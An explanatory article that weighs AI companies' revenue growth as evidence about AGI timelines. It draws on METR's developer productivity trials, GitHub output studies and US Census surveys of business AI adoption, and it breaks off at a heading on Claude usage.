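# AI adoption and productivity evidence, and what it says about reading AI revenue as a sign of AGI timelines

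## How AI revenue is used to argue about when AGI will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. AGI timelines are estimates of how many years remain until it exists, and short timelines put it within about five years. Forecasters base these estimates on benchmark scores, growth in computing power and surveys of researchers, but they also debate what AI companies' revenue implies. Some argue that these companies earn too little for AGI to be near, while others argue that their revenue is growing too fast for AGI to be far off.

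Arguments about AGI timelines that cite AI revenue usually use run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, typically a month's, scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $5 billion in October has a run rate of $60 billion, whatever it earned in the previous eleven months. The dispute also depends on diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms and jobs rather than improvement in the technology itself. For example, factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors that already worked well.

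Several steps separate what a model can do from what its maker earns. People who use the model on a task get some gain in speed or quality. A share of firms and workers adopt it, use it for some part of their work (the intensity of use), and pay AI companies for that use. The gains may later show up in workers' pay and the economy's output. Revenue measures only the spending, so anyone who argues from revenue to AGI is inferring capability from spending. Slow adoption or a price war between AI companies can make that inference unreliable.

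### The argument from low revenue

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, set out the sceptical case. His AGI is AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which is close to the definition above. The argument has four steps:

- AGI would spread through firms faster than human hires do.
- Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year between them, so firms would gladly spend trillions a year on AGI.
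- AI labs earn about "4 orders of magnitude" less.
- So current models are nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about speed, which counters the usual excuse that revenue is low only because firms are slow to change. Patel borrows the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away, and that AGI could do whatever they do. It could also read a company's entire Slack and Drive in minutes and pick up what other copies had learned. Employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, so hiring a person is risky, but a firm that wants another copy of a vetted model knows what it is getting. Patel calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope". He had made a similar case in June 2025, arguing that big companies hold back because the models lack fundamental abilities, not because their managers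 are stodgy (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Measurements from that year fitted this view fairly well, since AI's effects on productivity, adoption and the labour market all looked small.

The figure of "4 orders of magnitude" (a factor of 10,000) is wrong, though. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $30 billion at the start of 2026. Wages of $30 trillion are 1,000 times that, or three orders of magnitude more. Wages are arguably the wrong comparison anyway, because Patel claims that firms would spend "trillions" on AGI. Against $3 trillion, the gap was a factor of 100, which is still large enough to support his conclusion about the models of 2025. The correction matters more for estimating how fast the gap could close, because each order of magnitude takes about two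 years if revenue triples every year.

If all four steps hold, they show that nobody is selling AGI now, but not whether anyone will be by 2029. Concluding that AGI is distant requires another premise about how quickly the models will improve, and Patel doesn't base his on revenue. He thinks models lack continual learning, the ability to keep picking up skills on the job as people do, and that reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. He expects AGI "in the next decade or two". In a reply beneath *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a reader challenges his premise about speed, arguing that if AI first automates most of the coding inside the labs, 5 to 15 years of research at today's pace might take one to three.

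The claim about fast spread applies to AI that can replace a whole worker. If AI does most of a job but still needs a person for the rest, firms have to reorganise work around it, which is slow, and it may earn little until it can do the whole job. Patel himself observes that a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work comes from top performers, and that AI's impact might be "quite explosive" once models match them. If so, revenue stays modest until shortly before AGI, and modest revenue in 2025 is roughly what one would expect whether AGI was four years away or fifteen.

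Patel does not appear to have revised his view. In May 2026 the newest item on his essay list was still an audio version of the December piece. He returned to the subject in February in an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), which covered diffusion and the company's revenue projections. His December essay forecast that by 2030 models would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work. Revenue is well ahead of that schedule. This doesn't refute him, since he expected revenue of that size before AGI, but the revenue gap that sceptics can cite is shrinking each year.

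### The argument from fast growth

The opposing argument is based on revenue growth. One version, which forecasters debated in 2026, has two premises. The first is that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for three years, reaching about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025. The second is that the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. If tenfold growth continues, Anthropic would pass $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

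This version defines AGI differently, as the point at which removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing the humans would. The $100 billion floor rests on little more than a judgement that AGI was unlikely within 2026. The $10 trillion ceiling has a better rationale. It is about a tenth of world output, and if one company earned that much, the AI industry would probably make up half the economy or more, which is hard to imagine without AGI. The approach is appealing because revenue tracks what AI does in the world, whereas nobody knows which benchmark score or amount of computing power corresponds to AGI. But even its proponents doubted that tenfold growth would last.

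You and Bye combine Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue to remove the effect of Anthropic catching up with a rival that was once much larger. The combined run rate grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. If it only tripled each year from there, it would be 729 times larger after six years, or about $77 trillion. World output is now around $110 trillion, so frontier AI would reach the size of today's world economy in a little over six years. You and Bye call this extrapolation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. They use it to argue that either growth will slow down within about six years or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy by then.

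### Revenue in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed since August. The best figures come from its filings for a stock-market listing, which put its run rate at about $81 billion on 31 October, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Anthropic calculates the run rate by adding 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees to 12 times a month's subscription fees, so one strong month raises the total a lot. Revenue under standard accounting rules was $17.0 billion in the September quarter. That was twelve times the figure a year earlier but only 47% above the June quarter's, which had been well over double the March quarter's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weak relative to its rivals', and perhaps to the season, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.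 October's 14% rise is consistent with that. In the filing, Anthropic warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

Reports of OpenAI's revenue conflict. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion in late September. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives about $50 billion, unchanged over two months, with the quarter's performance nearly 20% below the company's own projections. The lower figure fits better with The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At a $70 billion annual rate, OpenAI would have earned almost $6 billion in September alone, leaving only about $2 billion each for July and August, which is less than its monthly average in the spring. Perhaps the $70 billion counts something else, such as signed contracts.

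| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7× |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5× |
| End of October 2026 | about $131 billion | between 2× and 3× |

The first four rows are from You and Bye. The last adds Ehsan's figure for Anthropic to the $50 billion that EconoTimes gives for OpenAI. The last growth rate is rough, because it covers less than three months and the dates don't line up exactly, but the change is large. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in early July, Wiblin (2026) said the two companies were on track for more than $200 billion by the end of the year. They would have needed to grow by half in the last two months of the year to reach that.

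Anthropic's slower growth after July is awkward for the tenfold argument. Its run rate was still ahead of a tenfold path on 31 October because it had grown so much in the spring. But Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put it just above $65 billion at the end of July, and reaching $81 billion three months later is a pace of about 2.4× a year. At that pace, Anthropic would reach $10 trillion in 2032 instead of at the end of 2028.

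The combined totals also mix two accounting methods. According to You and Bye, when a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the sale as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price. This inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. It affects revenue levels more than growth rates, but it also distorts growth rates if the share of sales made through cloud providers changes. An older concern, that the labs were increasing revenue by selling below cost, has mostly gone away. Wiblin cites a rise in Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026.

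### Objections to the growth argument

Fast-growing companies nearly always slow down. Moderna's revenue more than doubled in a single quarter of 2021 because of demand for Covid vaccines, and later collapsed. Within AI, You and Bye see a possible precedent in OpenAI, whose revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 because of ChatGPT, then threefold in 2024. Coding agents, which became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, may have produced a similar spurt. Computing power also limits growth. If a lab's computing power triples in a year, its revenue can grow tenfold only if it earns more than three times as much from each unit. The counterargument is that the usual slowdown should have started long ago, since technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both growing much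 faster than that in August.

A different objection is that revenue growth, even if real, doesn't point to AGI. AI that was excellent at programming, law and medicine but poor at much else could perhaps earn trillions of dollars if it had a decade to spread to every firm. That seems right for medium-sized revenues at least, and it weakens any argument based only on the level of revenue. Fast growth is harder to explain without AGI. If one company's revenue reached $10 trillion by 2029, there would hardly have been time to build products around slightly improved versions of today's models and reorganise whole industries to use them. AI that could step directly into people's jobs would be the likelier explanation.

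Another objection is that the argument is circular. If only AGI could bring in $10 trillion, then a forecast of $10 trillion already assumes AGI and can't be separate evidence for it. The same method would predict that any fast-growing company, such as a sandwich chain, will take over the world economy. I think this objection succeeds against the extrapolated revenue but not the observed revenue. Customers now pay $131 billion for AI, and that fact can be more probable on one view of AI than on another.

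### Progress or diffusion

How long revenue growth lasts depends partly, according to You and Bye, on whether it comes from diffusion or from progress in the models. Growth from diffusion fades within a few years, as the firms that can use a given model finish adopting it, while growth from progress can continue as long as the models keep improving. The two are hard to separate, because each new level of capability may start its own diffusion curve, and a series of such curves would look like one long exponential. They expect that revenue would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. If the combined run rate passed $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then froze, they add, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Revenue can therefore grow several times over without further progress towards AGI.

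Anthropic's customer numbers show how hard it is to separate the effect of diffusion on revenue from the effect of better models. By Ehsan's account, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Quarterly revenue grew by almost exactly the same factor. This looks like diffusion, but many of those customers may have crossed the threshold because better models gave them a reason to spend more.

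Besides being a sign of AGI, revenue can bring it closer by paying for computing power that goes into better models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses revenue in a formal model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead forecast when AI will reach a milestone they call the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is less than AGI, since coding is only one kind of cognitive work. The model tracks effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A major unknown is how much effective compute an Automated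 Coder requires. The August update uses revenue, along with "uplift" (how much AI already speeds up coding), to help estimate this requirement. The forecast date then depends on how fast effective compute grows, so the method doesn't simply extrapolate revenue.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 before the AI Futures Project added revenue. In November the project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Readers of its blog have objected to the revenue estimate because competition between labs could hold revenue down while capability rises, and trial projects and supplier-financed deals could push revenue up while capability stays the same.

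### How much a revenue figure should move an estimate

In such disputes, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

This example uses invented probabilities. Someone gives AGI within five years a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and the labs' combined revenue then triples in a year. If the tripling had a 60% chance of happening with AGI that close and a 30% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 4, and the 20% rises to 33%. But if adoption of existing models alone could easily have tripled revenue, so that the chance without near AGI was 50%, the ratio is 1.2 and the 20% rises only to 23%. The size of the increase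 therefore depends on how well ordinary adoption could explain the revenue growth, and that depends on how much AI helps with particular tasks, how many firms use it and how heavily they use it.

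## Whether AI makes experienced programmers faster: METR's trials

Researchers have measured AI's effect on work most closely in programming, and coding agents probably drove much of the recent growth in AI revenue. Researchers measure both the speed gain, which is the reduction in the time a given task takes, and the value gain, which is the increase in the value of all the work a person produces. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to estimate both. Its best-known result, from early 2025, is that AI made experienced programmers slower.

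### The 2025 trial

For METR's first trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who contribute regularly to large open-source projects. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial had four steps:

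1. Each developer listed real bug fixes and features that they wanted to work on anyway, splitting anything long into pieces of two hours or less.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip then allowed or barred AI for that task. When it allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.
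4. They recorded their screens, put the finished code through the project's usual review, and reported how long everything took, including changes that reviewers asked for.

Defining each task before the coin flip avoids a problem with earlier studies, which counted lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or by encouraging people to split up their work. METR measured time instead:

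$$S = \frac{\text{mean time with AI allowed}}{\text{mean time with AI barred}} - 1$$

If tasks take 90 minutes on average with AI and 120 without, S is 90/120 − 1, or −25%. A negative S means AI saved time.

Across 246 tasks, S was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. At that rate, a task that takes two hours without AI takes about two hours and 23 minutes with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts suggest that the tasks assigned to the AI condition happened to be slightly harder, and METR's regression corrects for this. The interval nearly reaches zero, so the trial is better evidence that AI didn't help these developers much than that it made their tasks take a fifth longer.

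The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (around 0.6), so their mistake was about AI's effect rather than about estimating in general. One participant, Domenic Denicola, who maintains the jsdom project, recalled that getting an agent to do repetitive work was like a game, and more fun than writing similar code over and over, but probably no faster.

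Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it even where it slowed them down. They also knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. AI did poorly in large, complex codebases, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Much of the knowledge the work required was also unwritten, such as why an odd-looking line of code was needed for older software to keep working. The trial was too small to test these causes separately. Lack of practice with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the result, because developers who had used it before slowed down about as much, although there were hints of a speed-up after 50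 hours of use.

METR cautioned that the slowdown doesn't show that AI fails to help most programmers, many of whom work on smaller, newer or less familiar code. It also doesn't rule out gains in the same setting from later models, or from better use of the models available at the time.

The trial also had a weakness that became much more serious later. The coin flip allows a fair comparison of the tasks developers submitted, but it can't correct for the tasks they withheld. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, another participant described withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks measured differ systematically from those left out.

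### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In results published in February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). METR called the first result "a speedup of -18%", which could be misread as a slowdown, but taking 18% less time means working about 22% faster. Both intervals include zero, and METR itself considers the data unreliable. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the result as a firm 18% productivity boost.

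The main reason is selection. By late 2025 more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. Together they take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

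METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when the coin flip meant they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimates a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 25% for the developer who gained most. To gauge how large the bias might be, TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the upper end of those observed, which raised the overall figure to about 20%. The true figure could be higher, because this method can only draw on gains that appear in the sample, and a saving from 20 hours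 to 2 is the sort that was missing from it.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In a pilot published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8×. This is evidence that better models still help skilled people, at least on a task with a clear numerical target. The result isn't comparable with those of the earlier trials, because it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

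### Speed gains and value gains

Even a perfect measurement of speed would leave the value gain uncertain, because people change what they work on when some tasks become cheap. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer uses the time saved to do eight of them. There are two ways to measure the speed gain:

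- The old workload of four documents and four pull requests used to take eight hours and now takes six, a gain of 33%.
- The new workload of four documents and eight pull requests would have taken twelve hours and now takes eight, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value usually falls between the speedup on the old workload and the speedup on the new one. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by 41%. The gap between the two speedups widens as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the speedup is 67% on the old workload and 200% on the new one, and value rises by 124%. People who look back on their work with AI are usually thinking of the new workload, so they tend to overstate the gain in value. METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", one that would have taken days by hand and that nobody would have bothered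 with before AI made it quick.

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. They reported a median speed gain of 3×. The median value gain they reported was between 1.4× and 2×, depending on how METR worded the question.

Even the lower figures are open to doubt. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such estimates can be, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people gave answers of 10× or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

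The respondents also put their value gain at 1.3× for March 2025, which was within the period when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. Most of them do different work from the developers in that trial, so both their estimate and the trial's result could be right. But 1.3× is close to the speedup those developers mistakenly thought they had.

Records of actual use can also overstate how much time AI saves. METR took 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5× to 13×. The METR researcher regards them as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because the transcripts leave out meetings and everything else people do without AI, and include many tasks they wouldn't have done without it. In a small sample of one person's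 pull requests, such tasks made up almost half the estimated hours.

### More code, less extra software

Two larger studies from 2026 use records of programmers' output instead of their impressions. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

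Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI, with a main estimate of a 46% gain. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't adopted yet, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. They think these estimates are too low because they miss benefits that build up with use. But the company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

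The extra output seems to have been real work. Pull requests got bigger, and the company didn't undo a larger share of them. But each reviewer handled twice as many, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The gain was about 12%, and not statistically significant, in repositories created before 2022, compared with 44% in newer ones. That fits METR's explanation for the slowdown in its first trial, where all the projects were large and mature.

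*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also measured finished software. It matched more than 100,000 AI-adopting developers on GitHub, a site for hosting code, with similarly active developers from a year earlier. AI raised commits (saved batches of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap between commits and releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

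Demirer and colleagues blame the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, 0.25, which means that one can't easily replace the other. At that elasticity, in a single stage where the two start with equal weight, even an unlimited supply of AI code would raise output by only 26% unless people also did more. The extra software may also have had little value. App stores gained many new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. However, the data exclude software that companies build for their own use, which could provide much of the benefit to paying customers.

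AI companies themselves may be gaining more. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the code is as good as before, each researcher's output has more than doubled, but others at METR disagree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company from the inside, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

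### Were customers paying for an illusion?

The 2025 trial is weak evidence that AI revenue that year overstated how useful AI was. The developers in the trial felt faster when they weren't, and revenue would overstate AI's usefulness if customers in general paid for it because of the same mistake. But the developers probably weren't typical customers, since few customers have spent five years on the same million lines of code. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and METR doubts that this was purely because they misjudged their productivity. Some of them found working with AI less effortful, which people will pay for even if it doesn't make them faster.

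The bigger problem for this reading is that AI tools were very cheap compared with programmers. In July 2025 the company that He and colleagues studied spent $42 a month per developer on Claude Code. At the $150 an hour METR paid developers, the tool pays for itself if it saves each developer 17 minutes a month, and nobody could tell by feel whether it did. Spending at that level is therefore equally weak evidence for a large gain and for an illusory one.

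By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer, worth nearly six hours of work. A company is less likely to spend that much by mistake, but it is still only about 4% of a working month, far less than the 46% gain in the main estimate. The level of spending could therefore greatly understate how useful the tools were. Its growth, however, would greatly overstate how fast they were becoming more useful, because spending per developer rose about twentyfold in those nine months while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

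The opposite inference is that developers who refuse to work without AI must be getting real value from it. There is something to this. METR was offering $50 an hour for work that people had chosen themselves, and some turned it down to avoid doing half of it without AI. That costs them something, unlike an answer to a survey. (The median respondent to METR's survey claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, which METR treats as weak evidence.)

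But developers' refusal to work without AI is evidence of higher productivity only if they can judge their own speed, and in 2025 they misjudged it by 39 percentage points. One developer from the first trial, in which AI slowed the group down, said they were unlikely to join another because they didn't want to go without AI on half their tasks. Comfort and habit could explain much of this reluctance. A participant in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers who have relied on agents for a year may also have become slower without them, which would make AI look more valuable even if they produced no more than before.

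The inference is safer for 2026 than it would have been for 2025, because the output records that He and colleagues analysed, which don't depend on how anyone feels, also point to a gain. METR has suggested a more direct test that involves asking people how much money they would accept to lose AI for a month, and then taking it away from some of them. It would also ask employers, since they get most of the benefit when an employee produces more.

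## How many businesses use AI, and for what: the Census surveys and Anthropic's Economic Index

AI companies' revenue from businesses depends on how heavily businesses use AI and on the adoption rate, which is the share of firms or workers that report any use of AI in a stated period. The two can change by very different amounts. For example, the software company that raised its spending on Claude Code twentyfold was already an adopter, so the increase wouldn't have changed the adoption rate.

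### The Census Bureau's survey

The Census Bureau measures AI adoption among US firms through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It splits a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm employers into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the questionnaire every twelve weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Only about 10% of firms respond, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). That gives the Bureau about 20,000 responses each time, but if firms that use AI are more or less likely to reply than others, the published adoption rate will be off by an unknown amount.

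The Bureau has worded its AI question in three ways:

- From September 2023 it asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share saying yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment*.
- From 17 November 2025 it asked about AI "in any of its business functions". The first survey with this wording gave 17.3%, and the one covering the two weeks to 4 October 2026 gave 24.6%, by the figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.
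- From 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The first two surveys gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

Most of the jump from 10% to 17% came from the change of wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains that the original question was about production rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the new wording raised the reported rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. That makes sense if consultants use AI to produce what they sell, while manufacturers mostly use it in the office.

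Growth within each series is easier to interpret. The rate rose 3.9 percentage points (68%) in the last year of the old wording and 7.3 points (42%) in the 46 weeks to early October 2026.

The switch to "Super Intelligence" seems to have made little difference. The drop from 24.6% to 24.2% is well within sampling error, and it is fairer to compare each panel's answers with its own from twelve weeks earlier. By Kent Applied's figures, the rate rose over twelve weeks by 2.4 and 2.6 points for the first two panels to get the new wording, and by 2.1 to 3.2 points for the four panels before them. The October question also gives different examples, such as coding and customer-service agents instead of machine learning and voice recognition, so the two changes could each have a small effect that offsets the other.

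It is easy to read too much into small changes in this survey. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The rate among firms with 250 or more employees, averaged over six surveys, had fallen from about 14% in July to 12% in August. Only about 2% of responses, or some 440 per survey, come from firms that large, so their rate in a single survey has a margin of error of at least three points either way. Averaging removes much of the noise, and the dip may have been real, but it had lasted only a couple of months. When Willison redrew the chart a year later, the rate for large firms had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Those figures use the broader question, so they can't show whether the old series recovered, but large firms clearly didn't go on abandoning AI. Anyone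 who concluded from the chart that demand had peaked would have badly underestimated the labs' revenue in 2026.

The Bureau has also twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease, and two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, according to Tabarrok. These are probably shares of the firms that use AI rather than of all firms, because 5.4% reported an effect in the first round, when only about 5% of all firms used AI. The figures count firms rather than jobs, so they could miss large cuts at a few big employers.

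This evidence also comes mostly from firms that use AI lightly. Of the firms using AI, 57% apply it in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, strategy or IT. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that employment decreases were more common among firms that used AI in more functions and had invested more in changing their operations around it. The near absence of job effects is therefore weak evidence about how heavier use would affect employment.

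### Why other measures give higher rates

Some measures of adoption are almost five times as high as the Census Bureau's. Allen compares the Bureau's measure with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) uses payment data instead of survey answers. Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment, so it can see which of its customers pay for AI. The highest rate comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

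| What the rate counts | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI (Census Bureau) | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
| Businesses that pay for AI (Ramp) | March 2026 | 50% |
| Firms in four countries that use AI (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |
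| US firms that use AI according to executives, weighted by employment (Allen) | November 2025 | 78% |
| Organisations that use AI (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 88% |

Weighting accounts for some of the gap. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of the total but employ over half of all workers. Suppose nine firms with 10 workers each don't use AI and one firm with 210 workers does. The adoption rate is 10% if each firm counts equally and 70% if firms are weighted by employment. Large firms are the most likely to use AI, so weighting by employment raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%.

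Allen thinks the surveys disagree mainly because they sample different populations and count different units. But the Atlanta Fed's 78% is also weighted by employment and dates from the same months as the Census Bureau's 32%, so most of the gap between them needs another explanation. Allen suggests several possible reasons. Firms answering the Census Bureau may assume it means substantial use, about a tenth of them say they don't know, and senior managers may feel pressure to say yes. Workers also sometimes use AI without any decision by the firm. In the Census data, 23% of firms said their workers used AI in their tasks, but only 18% said the business used it.

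Ramp's figure is a share of its own customers, who are probably younger and more technical than the average firm. Payment data also miss free tools and AI features inside other software, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out. A firm with a single cheap subscription counts as an adopter.

### How heavily adopters use it

All of these rates count any use, and most use is light. In November 2025, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% used it every day. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. According to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), 45% of workers used AI for their jobs by May 2026. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it, but fewer than 3% of individual tasks had an adoption rate above 50%.

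Spending is even more uneven. TechInformed reported that the median adopter among Ramp's customers spent $12 a month per employee in the summer of 2026, while the median among the top 1% of adopters was $7,401. If 99 firms spent $12 per employee and one firm of the same size spent $7,401, that firm would account for 86% of the total. The real share must be lower, because many firms in between spend far more than $12. The figures include rented GPUs, so some of the top spenders are probably building their own AI products.

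Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced a shift towards tracking spending per employee, on the grounds that adoption is "rapidly approaching 100%". That seems premature, since Ramp's own measure of adoption was 56% in July and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that growth in adoption slowed in August. But spending per employee is more useful than the adoption rate for explaining AI revenue.

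### What people use Claude for

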